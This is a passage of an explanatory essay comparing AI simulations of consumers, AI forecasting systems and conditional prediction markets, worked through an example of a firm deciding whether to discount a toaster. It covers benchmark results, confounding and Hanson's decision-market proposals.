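Records of behaviour, such as purchases, show how often people ordinarily do something. Randomised trials show what people do when one thing changes and everything else stays the same. Park considers trials perhaps the most valuable of the three kinds of data, and the hardest to get, because the real world happens only once. Simile therefore runs its own trials with real stakes, such as an experimental online shop that delivers what participants buy.

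The appliance firm would want interviews, card records and a trial. An interview might reveal that a customer hates throwing things away, and card records might show that she replaces her toaster every six years. Only a trial would show whether customers like her would replace their toasters early for $6 off.

Park overstates what trials provide by describing them as data about causal mechanisms. A trial measures a causal effect, which may come from new customers or from existing ones buying early. A model trained on thousands of trials might learn which effects tend to occur together, but the trial data don't include the reasons for them.

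Simile uses this data partly to change a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It could instead describe each person in a prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Park thinks a prompt is enough when the model already has the right "social physics" and lacks only a description of the situation. When the model's representation of how people behave is wrong or incomplete, he thinks it has to be retrained.

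Park gives two reasons for thinking that general-purpose models have such gaps. The models learn mostly from the web, which records what people say much better than what they do. And AI companies train them to be rational, while people often aren't. A model asked how to get home from Stanford would probably suggest a car or a bus, but Park used to walk for 40 minutes because it helped him think. He told Sequoia Capital that general-purpose models had roughly stopped improving as simulators of people, even as they grew larger.

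Some evidence suggests that retraining helps. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in 210 experiments to train a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-14B. The spread of answers it predicted was 13% closer to the human spread than the one predicted by OpenAI's GPT-4o. This shows that data from experiments can make up for a large difference in size, but not that the retrained model would beat the best models of late 2026, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

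### Populations without interviews

Aaru, a New York company founded in 2024, starts its simulations from records instead of conversations. Its *How a simulation works* lists public data on population, work, health and prices, and licensed data on card transactions, visits to places, web searches and media use. The company weighs these sources against one another and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

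The simulation then has to turn statistics into simulated people, whose traits must fit together. A simulated population can match the census on age, income and employment and still, in Aaru's example, fill its classrooms with retirees. In some countries, women, but not men, leave paid work during the years when raising children is most common. A model that linked work to age and to sex separately, but not to both together, would put those absences at the wrong ages.

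If every trait has eight levels, three traits can combine in 512 ways and six in 262,144, far too many for any survey to have respondents for each combination. Aaru therefore keeps only the relationships between traits that noticeably change the fitted population, and draws complete profiles from the resulting network.

Both companies model individuals and groups. Simile trains an individual-level model, which takes a description of one person and a stimulus, such as a question or a price, and a population-level model, which takes a description of a group. Aaru explains that if training fits only individuals, each may look plausible while the totals are wrong, for example because every simulated shopper is slightly too likely to buy a toaster. If training fits only the totals, they can be right even when the simulated individuals are not coherent. The firm might then predict sales correctly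 at today's price but have the wrong customers buying, and so misjudge the effect of the discount.

Aaru's argument for using records is that people are "poor predictors of their own behavior" (*What we're doing here*). Cofounder Ned Koh gives an example in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026). In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh says the true figure is 20% to 30%, and the figure from Aaru's simulated respondents was roughly 40%. He argues that competitors who train on surveys copy people's mistakes about themselves, while Aaru trains on outcomes such as purchases and election results. Koh has not disclosed how the system does this.

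虎嗅网's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese article on the industry, describes a choice between fidelity to individuals, which is Simile's goal, and speed and scale, which are Aaru's. Simile can check a digital twin by asking the person it models the same question. Aaru's profiles don't correspond to particular people, so its predictions can be checked only against totals, such as the result of the 2024 presidential election, which showed it to be wrong. But records cover people who would never sit for an interview, and they don't depend on anyone's honesty.

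Investors valued Simile at $2 billion in July 2026, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Aaru's headline valuation was $1 billion in December 2025, though some of its investors paid a lower price.

### Three products under one name

Companies use the word "simulation" for at least three services, and Park's argument fits them unequally well.

The simplest form of AI simulation is to question simulated respondents one at a time. The appliance firm asks a thousand of them whether they would buy a toaster for $30, and gets something like an opinion poll. It can also ask them why, but the exercise doesn't test the reasons they give.

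A firm can also test variants by showing the same respondents the toaster at $30 and at $24. Human shoppers remember the first price when they see the second, but the firm can reset a simulated shopper to the same starting point and change only the price. At least within the model, it can then see how each shopper would respond to either price, which is impossible with people. By changing other details one at a time, such as the price of the rival's toaster, the firm can also rule out some explanations for a difference in responses.

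In Park's electric-car example, the company would only have to ask simulated drivers about all of its cars, with and without the advertisement, to see that the advertisement lowers interest in its other models. But somebody has to think of asking about them.

The third service lets agents interact over time, as they did in Smallville. A shopper might tell a neighbour about the discount, the neighbour might put off buying until the next one, and the rival might cut its own price in response. These steps can happen without anyone asking about each one, provided the agents are able to take them. The run also records who did what and when.

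Only a simulation in which people interact can show a mechanism in the full sense that Park and Liang claim, with steps that pass from one person to another and build up over time. Testing variants can reveal part of the mechanism inside one customer's decision, while questioning may at most suggest what to test. Even a complete record of an interactive run gives only the order of events. To find out whether Maria's invitation brought Klaus to the party, the researchers would have to remove it and rerun the two days, preferably many times.

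Much of what customers buy is closer to a poll. Simile promises on its home page to show "how and why" people respond to change, but the uses it lists are mostly finding audiences, understanding segments and testing concepts. Park says customers usually start by testing a product idea or a message, and may later have agents try a product for ten minutes or have many agents rehearse an earnings call. Aaru describes a run in which agents answer questions, and doesn't mention them talking to each other.

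Leaving out interaction between agents can be sensible. One of the podcast's hosts said that people mostly shop alone, and that silent agents are far cheaper to run. The other replied that people often buy what those around them buy. Park said that whether to include interaction depends on the question. For a $24 toaster, the first host is probably right about most shoppers, but a simulation with silent agents would not capture effects such as everyone learning to wait for a discount.

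### One run, choice by choice

A run of the toaster question might go as follows. The stages mostly follow Aaru's account, with interaction added.

| Stage | What happens | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The firm looks for the price that brings in the most toaster revenue | What counts as success, and over how long |
| Population | The operators create 10,000 agents for each of three groups: bargain hunters, loyal customers and people setting up home | Which groups to include and how to describe them |
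| Data | They combine census tables, card purchases and interviews | Which sources to trust when they disagree |
| Traits | They draw profiles in which age, income and housing fit together | Which traits to link |
| Behaviour | A language model, trained on past experiments, generates responses | The model, its training data, the prompt and the memory settings |
| Stimulus | Agents see the toaster at $30 or $24, next to the rival's at $25 | The options, their wording and what else is on the shelf |
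| Interaction | Agents shop weekly and talk to neighbours for a year | Who meets whom, what they can do and which outside events occur |
| Repetition | The operators run each price 100 times | How much randomness to allow and when to stop |
| Output | They report revenue at each price and the steps behind it | Which results to count and how much error to accept |

Some of these choices can determine the result. If the run stops after a year, it can't show whether early customers stay away in the second. If the operators don't let the rival change its price, no price war will break out. If they do, much depends on how well they have simulated the rival's chief executive. Crowds are easier to simulate than individuals because people's quirks partly cancel out. Koh told Roytburg that Aaru had tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell but could not predict what they would do, even with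 decades of their public statements.

Repeating a simulation shows how much its outcome depends on chance. Park distinguishes simulations that converge on similar results from those that diverge. In a simulated social network, a few members end up with most of the connections almost regardless of how it starts, so small errors do little harm. A simulated election or outbreak of war may end differently each time, so Park would run it perhaps 100 times and report how often each result occurred.

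If toaster revenue falls in 62 of 100 simulated runs, the 62% describes the simulator. It is a forecast for the firm only to the extent that the simulator resembles the market. Running the simulation 10,000 times would measure the same tendency more precisely, but it wouldn't make the simulator match the market any better. The same is true of adding agents. Park says customers want large populations mainly to pick out small groups, not to get stronger statistics.

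A simulation can meet an accuracy threshold and still mispredict the effect of a decision. Simile measures the gap between real and simulated answers by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. Park considers anything below 0.15 quite strong evidence for making decisions. When the only answers are "buy" and "don't buy", a distance of 0.15 is an error of 15 percentage points. Suppose 30% of real shoppers would buy at the full price and 40% at the discount. A simulation that put the figures at 42% and 30% would pass at both prices but wrongly predict that the discount reduces sales. This case is worse than typical, because errors at the two prices will often be in the same direction and partly cancel. But a firm that wants to know the effect of a discount should check how well the simulator has predicted such differences.

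Park's interviewer at Sequoia Capital asked why a company shouldn't just run 1,000 Facebook ads and count the clicks. Park answered that only some kinds of people respond to ads, and that a simulation can test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 different groups, whereas companies now test five or ten ideas at most. But testing more ideas also makes chance more likely to inflate the top score. If 1,000 ideas are equally good and the simulator's estimate of each one's appeal is typically off by five percentage points in a random direction, the top idea will look about 16 points better than average purely by luck. A firm can guard against this by using the simulation to choose ten ideas and then testing those on real customers.

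## The case for AI forecasters instead of either

The appliance firm needs traders who care about toasters to run a market, and it needs a believable population and many correct design choices to run a simulation. With an AI forecaster, it only has to supply a question. The forecaster's supporters think it can return a probability, the reasons for it and an answer to "what if we cut the price?" on almost any subject for a few dollars.

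### A forecast for $8

After some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end respiratory infections, Alexander (2026) asked a system made by the company FutureSearch how likely the American rate of colds was to halve by 2040. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the system returned an estimate of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. Its explanation was that several things would all have to go right. Researchers would need something that worked against more than 200 viruses, and would have to get it through trials and approval on a tight timetable. People would have to keep using a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. Somebody would also have to measure the result, although the US has no routine count of colds.

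A philanthropist could do more with this than with a contract trading at 7 cents. If people won't use sprays, for example, the money might be better spent on cleaning the air.

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a research routine. Cassi AI's program breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters it, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final forecast. The forecasting website Metaculus runs much simpler bots. Its standard prompt gives the model a summary of the news and has it write how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo.

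The reasons an AI forecaster writes may not be what produced its answer, as with a simulated shopper. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer. The reasons are still useful because a reader can check them separately, for example by looking up whether the US counts colds.

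Alexander put the same question to a second system, from the company Preseen, and to a human superforecaster. The system gave 8.8% and the superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know until 2040.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Like Park, he thinks decision-makers can do little with the probability of a single outcome, but having a panel of human forecasters assess every alternative is often too slow and expensive. At FutureSearch's price, the appliance managers could get forecasts for 20 different discounts for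 $160.

### How they compare with the best people

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in late 2025 superforecasters, the best human forecasters, still had a modest lead over AI on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, had guessed that AI would need 10–15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. Cowen looks right so far, because in July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi entered the best of these systems, and xAI and Google DeepMind entered others.

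ForecastBench combines dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had already caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because looking up a lot of numbers helps with those. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

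Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, so even the best forecasters scored closer to random guessing than to perfection. A forecaster could get 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happened, for a Brier score of about 0.097.

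The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the institute must adjust for difficulty using a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable every month. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but its objection to what "parity" means here is fair.

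Its other complaint, which bears more on whether AI can replace markets, is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the site, including the superforecasters, and found none that clearly beat the price they had been given, after allowing for the number of tests. If Cassi ties with the superforecasters, that may be partly because both follow the same market prices. When the *Financial Times* compared an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, the AI did as well as the market, but its explanations described heavy use of market-based trackers.

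An AI forecaster that mostly repeats the market price adds little when that price is already available. Its record on questions with a market also overstates how well it can forecast things without one, such as toaster sales.

Metaculus offers a better comparison, because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, and a score of zero for the bots means a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. But four of the professionals finished above every bot in the individual rankings. Combining bots helped only when the bots were good;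 a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026, and on August 20 a bot led the summer contest, with four more in the top ten. De Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. That seems right, because a leaderboard rewards answering many questions as well as answering them accurately.

Businesses are starting to run their own tests of AI forecasters. Roberts (2026, *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*) found that the startup Samaya beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. That result would be very unlikely if each case were an independent coin toss. But companies report earnings above the estimates much more often than below them, so a program that raised every estimate slightly might also do well.

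The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The contests behind this comparison have not tested any forecast as distant as 2040.

### From conditional forecasts to causal ones

The questions in the contests are mostly about what will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes two kinds of question on which AI forecasters might not have the same success.

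One is the conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander's impression was that the systems hadn't entirely understood the concept. The researchers, who are working on a new test, expect gradual improvement but think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters.

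The other is the causal forecast. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. If it then stayed bad, a bad economy would be more likely after a Democratic win even if the win did no harm. Market prices have the same problem. Alexander wondered whether one could tell an AI to answer the causal question. The researchers weren't keen on that, but they pointed out that a causal forecast is basically a combination of conditional ones. The forecaster adds other facts to the condition, such as the state of the economy before the election, and compares cases that differ only in who wins.

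For the appliance firm, the important other fact is whether the rival undercuts it. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance of that at 50%, and gives these chances of a fall in sales:

| | Full price | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Rival undercuts the firm | 80% | 60% |
| Rival doesn't | 44% | 20% |
| Average of the two rows | 62% | 40% |

Only the firm's price changes within each row, and the discount lowers the risk by 20 percentage points in one row and 24 in the other. The two rows are equally likely, so the average effect is 22 points.

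An ordinary conditional forecast mixes the rows in different proportions. If the firm discounts nine times in ten when the rival undercuts it, and one time in ten otherwise, then the rival undercuts it in nine of every ten discount years. The chance of a fall given a discount is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 56%. Given full price it is only about 48%. This makes the discount look harmful, even though the forecaster's beliefs are the same as in the calculation where it looks helpful.

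Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations. As Alexander says, it would be crazy to ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI could make them. At $8 each, the forecasts would cost about $8,200, and probably much less if the AI reused research across them. People have tried smaller versions. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters sketched simplified networks of linked questions about the risks of AI, producing 75 questions in all.

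The calculation gives a causal effect only if every important confounder is among the factors. If nobody lists the rival, the forecaster will again give 56% and 48%. If the firm also tends to discount when fewer people are moving house, and nobody lists that, the answer will be wrong even if the forecaster includes the rival and adds hundreds of branches for other factors.

AI forecasters have an advantage over the firm's own records here, because they can learn about rivals and house moves from the news even if the firm never recorded them. But they can't find the reason for a discount by searching if nobody published it. For example, the sales director might cut the price as a precaution after hearing worrying things from a few large shops.

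The list can also include too much. If the rival lowers its price in response to the discount, that cut is one of the discount's effects. A forecaster that held the rival's price fixed while varying the firm's own would leave the price war out of its answer. So the list should contain only facts settled before the decision, and somebody has to know which facts those are.

Finally, the individual forecasts have to be good, and most of them describe combinations that will never occur. Alexander says that at least one company already does something like this, but that there are no studies of how well it works.

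### Replaying a world 1,000 times

History runs only once, so claims about what would have happened under different conditions can't be checked directly. In 2017, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, proposed a way around this in a programme called FOCUS ("forecasting counterfactuals in uncontrolled settings"). Forecasters would read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*, a strategy game about building empires. The organisers could then rerun a game with something changed and score the forecasters' claims against the result.

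*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The researchers run a simulated world up to some point, save it, and generate a report on its state and history. The model being tested sees only this report and the questions. The researchers then replay the world from the saved point, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers, which removes most of the luck from scoring. If a disaster strikes in 300 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability is about 30%. A forecast of 50% then gets an excess Brier score of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04, whatever happens in any single replay.

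They tested 24 models on three simulators:

| Simulator | What it simulates | Worlds | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | A city, in an open-source version of *SimCity* | 15 cities, each saved at two points | Rare events |
| FreeCiv | Five computer-run civilisations, in a clone of *Civilization* | 8 games | Forecasts after learning a new fact |
| Starsim | An epidemic among 5,000 people in each region | 4 regions | Effects of vaccination |

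These were general-purpose models, and the researchers mostly set them to do as little reasoning as possible, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a system like Cassi's would do.

In the city game, every model overestimated the chance of rare events. The researchers asked each model 940 questions about events with a true chance of 5% or less. The true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Always forecasting 5% would have beaten every model, but that requires knowing in advance that the events are rare. Sixteen models beat a fairer baseline, which was how often the same kind of event happened in the other cities. More capable models overestimated less. A firm that used these models to list unlikely disasters would probably spend too much on insurance.

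In the strategy game, a model first made a forecast, then learned one true fact about what happened next, and forecast again. The researchers compared the second forecast with the replays in which the fact held, so this tested P(Y | X). Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they were bad at judging how far to move, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a baseline that ignored the new fact and used only how often the event happened in other games.

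That result is weaker evidence against the models' conditional reasoning than it sounds, because most of the error came from not knowing how these games usually go. The models' excess score averaged 0.119, against 0.064 for the baseline. A forecaster who knew the true probability before learning the new fact, and then ignored that fact completely, would have scored 0.015. The models' starting probabilities were wrong, and a sensible adjustment for the new fact couldn't correct them.

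The epidemic test comes closest to what the appliance managers want. The models received a report with the disease's characteristics and the number of infections up to day 20, and had to forecast how many more people would catch it by day 40 or day 60. The vaccination version added one sentence about a vaccine that 25%, 50% or 90% of people would receive on day 21 and that would cut their chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

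This is an easy test, because anybody would expect fewer infections after a mass vaccination. The forecasts without vaccination are a better test of whether the models captured how the epidemic spreads. The researchers compared those forecasts with the standard SIR equations, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. New infections occur at a rate of βSI/N, where S is the number of susceptible people, I is the number of infected people, N is the population, and β measures how easily the disease spreads. Only 7 of the 24 models beat these equations, even though the report contained everything needed to use them. An AI forecaster that can run code might do much better just by solving them.

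The vaccination questions also involved no confounding. The models were told that the vaccine would arrive on day 21, so they never had to work out whether places that vaccinate differ from places that don't. The test shows whether a model can predict the result of a stated intervention in a disease that has been described to it. A natural next use for the saved games would be to test whether anyone can build a sound causal forecast from 1,024 conditional ones, which this test did not examine.

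Some of the results seem to carry over to the real world. A model's score on these simulated worlds closely follows its general ability, and its ranking agrees well with two leaderboards of real forecasts, though only weakly with ForecastBench's. The researchers also found that models underestimated how large outcomes could get in both settings. The models named figures that they thought the outcomes had only a 25% chance of exceeding. Outcomes exceeded those figures 56% of the time in the strategy game, 150 turns ahead, and 82% of the time with historical data on American measles cases, 20 weeks ahead.

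### Forecasts of AI itself

Human forecasters have similarly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts estimated 8.6%. An AI did win gold by then. The experts also underestimated progress on three standard tests of language models, and the Forecasting Research Institute noted that superforecasters underestimated it even more.

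AI forecasters have also underestimated AI's progress, according to Alexander. He reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander says some experts don't think there is a problem. The misses also aren't independent, because a single mistake about the speed of progress can make dozens of forecasts wrong. But he says forecasters' estimates have been too low every year, and they have had several chances to correct for it.

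Forecasters' habits of starting from past frequencies and leaning towards the status quo may be partly to blame. These habits work well when the world changes slowly, and Metaculus builds them into its bots' instructions, but they work badly for something that keeps speeding up. This hardly matters for forecasts of next year's toaster sales, but a firm deciding how many programmers to train for 2030 should be much more wary of these forecasts.

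## Whether market prices can show what a decision would cause

The appliance managers could put their question about the discount to traders as well as to an AI forecaster. They would open two conditional markets, which refund every bet unless a stated condition comes true. Contracts in both would pay $1 if the firm meets its sales target. The condition in one market would be that the firm discounts, and in the other that it keeps its full price, so everyone who bet in the market for the rejected option would get their money back.

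Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, the slides of a 2002 talk, shows how to get the same result from ordinary contracts. Suppose one contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if the firm discounts, and another costs 20 cents and pays $1 if the firm both discounts and meets its target. Dividing 20 by 50 gives a 40% chance of meeting the target in the cases where the firm discounts.

Hanson had suggested in 1999 that an organization could run a conditional market for each of its options and use the prices to choose between them, an arrangement known as a decision market. A company's board might compare the share price that traders expect if it fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson soon called government by decision market "futarchy". Voters would choose a measure of success, such as national welfare, and the government would adopt whatever policies traders expected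 to raise it.

### How a helpful discount comes to look harmful

Suppose demand for toasters next year is equally likely to be weak or strong. The discount raises the chance of meeting the sales target by 10 percentage points either way, from 20% to 30% if demand is weak and from 70% to 80% if it is strong. The managers can see orders coming in from shops, which traders can't. They discount 80% of the time when demand is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. On average, 100 such years would go like this:

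| | Discount years | Target met | Full-price years | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 40 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Strong demand | 10 | 8 | 40 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Traders who knew all these figures would price the target at 40% with a discount and 60% without. A manager who read the gap between the prices as the discount's effect would think it lowers the chance of meeting the target by 20 points, when it raises it by 10. If the managers decided by tossing a coin, half of the discount years would have strong demand, and the prices would be 55% with a discount and 45% without.

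Nobody can make money by correcting the misleading prices. A trader who knows that the discount helps might want to buy the discount contract at 40 cents and keep buying until the price reached 55. But the exchange refunds those bets unless the managers discount, and in the years when they do, the firm meets its target 40% of the time. A contract bought at 55 cents therefore loses 15 cents on average in those years. Traders make money by estimating P(Y | X) correctly, and they lose money if they trade on P(Y | do X) instead.

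The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made this objection in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, comparing conditional markets to observational studies in medicine. One market put the chance of somebody launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might do other dangerous things. Dynomight thinks the first explanation is probably right, but the prices would look the same under either explanation.

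An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), shows that the problem can arise even when nobody has secret information. In its imaginary world, everyone knows that the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack on America is 2/7 whether Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush becomes president. Everyone also knows that a rebel may overthrow Kim Jong-un before the election, which would remove the danger and make Bush more likely to win. The market would put the chance of an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, and voters who followed it would choose Bush even though electing him wouldn't reduce the risk.

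A commenter pointed out that if people knew Kim's fate when they traded, the two prices would be equal. Anders_H agreed that the timing matters. The problem arises when people trade first, then learn something, and then decide.

### Letting the market decide

Hanson's defence in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) depends on the order of events. He accepts that prices are biased if traders set them before new information appears and that information then influences the decision. He says he has discussed this "decision selection bias" since 1999, and that organizations can avoid it by letting people with access to the decision-maker's information trade and by announcing the moment of decision just before it comes.

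In the toaster example, both parts of this advice work. If the sales director can trade and sees that orders are weak, she moves the prices to 30% with the discount and 20% without. If orders are strong, she moves them to 80% and 70%. The discount is 10 points ahead in both cases. Alternatively, the managers could ignore their order book and promise to choose the option with the higher price. Traders could then infer nothing about demand from the choice, and uninformed traders would price the options at 55% and 45%.

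Both have serious drawbacks for a real firm. If the sales director trades, the rival can infer from prices of 30% and 20% that demand is weak. The firm would also have to let its managers bet on results they can influence, and if its shares are publicly traded, its lawyers would probably object. A firm that obeys the market instead can't act on anything its managers know and traders don't. It also has to choose a single measure of success, as *Prediction Markets are Confounded* notes, because two measures might favour different options. Managers who had promised to maximise the chance of meeting this year's target couldn't then choose a different option to improve next year's sales.

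Hanson thinks the bias is rare even without these precautions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagines traders who have only a rough idea of what a company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while the board knows both values exactly. In the worst case he could construct, prices favour keeping an executive whom the board should fire. Few of the other relationships he tried between the two values caused problems. But this can't show how often real boards resemble the bad cases, and firms commonly discount when demand is weak.

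Even when a market's prices determine the decision, the market can go wrong depending on when information arrives. Dynomight proposed a test with two coins, which Bolton Bailey ran in 2025 on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading ended, the organiser would reveal which kind coin B was. After trading closed, he would flip whichever coin had the higher price, pay out if it landed heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

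Coin A is slightly better, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B soon rose to 90%. The traders had good reason to bid it up. They would win if coin B was all heads, and if it was all tails, its price would collapse and they would get their money back. A price of 90% is about right if there is a 14% chance that the market picks the wrong coin after the reveal.

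By the time trading ended, the prices had absorbed the news and were correct, as Hanson would expect. So Dynomight described a harder version, in which trading might end at any time, possibly before the reveal. Suppose the reveal and the end of trading are equally likely to come first. People who buy coin B get a refund only if the reveal comes first and shows tails, which happens 20.5% of the time. They win 59% of the time, so a fair price is 0.59/0.795, or 74 cents. Coin A is worth 60 cents. If trading ends before the reveal, coin B is flipped because its price is higher, even though it is the worse coin. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of being all heads were as low as 43%.

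Hanson agrees that these prices are biased right up to the decision. He proposes holding a separate decision market just before each moment when the decision might happen, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

The Manifold newsletter argues that the coin test is contrived, and compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a real problem for republics but not a reason to give up on them. The criticism is fair about the exact odds, which nobody knows in real decisions, but less fair about the reveal, because firms regularly receive sales figures and managers often act on them. The "wait" option would deal with this, but the appliance firm would need a new set of markets every week, and it would struggle to find enough traders for even one set.

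A post from January 2026, *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias survives even if the market decides and no outside information arrives. Suppose somebody proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would do the country slightly more harm than good. Traders may reason that the market would approve it only if other traders knew the economy was strong. They would then pay more for contracts that count if the market approves the bull, and the higher price could get it approved.

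That could well happen while people are still trading and each of them knows only a little about the economy. It seems less likely at the end, when everyone can see which price is higher and they learn almost nothing new from approval. If the price for rejecting the bull is too low then, someone rich enough can buy those contracts until rejection wins, and expect to profit when the economy does better than the price implied. A trader without enough money to change the decision will just get a refund.

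The post acknowledges that its evidence from a real company is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford ran internal markets on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if Ford tested it on them. Features with low or middling prices did much worse than those prices implied, which is what selection bias would produce. But Ford may have refunded some of the bets that the researchers counted as losses.

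### Deciding at random once in a while

Refunds also give experts a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. Market prices imply a 2/3 chance that solar would make a profit and a 2/5 chance that wind would. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company chooses wind, cancels the solar market and pays her nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she earns money for correcting the solar forecast.

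Chen and colleagues credit the idea behind this example to Othman and Sandholm. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that a rule that chooses without any randomness cannot give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Nobody will test a forecast about an option that the company is certain to reject. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices. Dividing each payoff by the chance that its option is chosen then makes honest forecasts the most profitable.

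They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that the random rule can still strongly favour the option that looks best. Suppose the appliance firm follows the prices 95% of the time and tosses a coin the other 5%. If the discount is ahead, the firm has a 97.5% chance of discounting and a 2.5% chance of keeping its full price. Bets on full price therefore pay 40 times as much when they count. Traders now have reason to price the options at 55% and 45%, and the coin toss lowers the firm's chance of meeting the target by only a quarter of a percentage point. The same rule would have fixed the coin test, because the organiser would occasionally have flipped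 coin B even after revealing that it was all tails, and early buyers would then have lost many times their stake.

However, those large payoffs require both the sponsor and the traders to risk more money. In the small market described earlier, with b = 100, the sponsor could lose at most $69.3. Multiplying payoffs by 40 raises that maximum to about $2,770, and traders have to put up 40 times as much money to cover their own possible losses. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, proposes an insurance scheme that moves the sponsor's risk to a third party, who would presumably charge for it.

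The firm must also be willing to act on the result of the coin flip. Keeping a toaster at full price for a year is a tolerable mistake, but few boards would accept a 2.5% chance of closing a profitable factory. They could leave closure out of the market, but then they would learn nothing about it. Dynomight likes random decisions in general but hopes NATO won't use them for no-fly zones.

Dynomight's own version is simpler. The managers roll a 20-sided die. On a 20, a coin flip decides whether there is a discount, and the bets on that choice count. On any other roll, everyone gets a refund and the managers do what they like, which can include following the prices. Each bet counts only one time in 40, and payoffs aren't scaled to make up for this, so the $2 the shop assistant expected to make in the earlier example shrinks to 5 cents.

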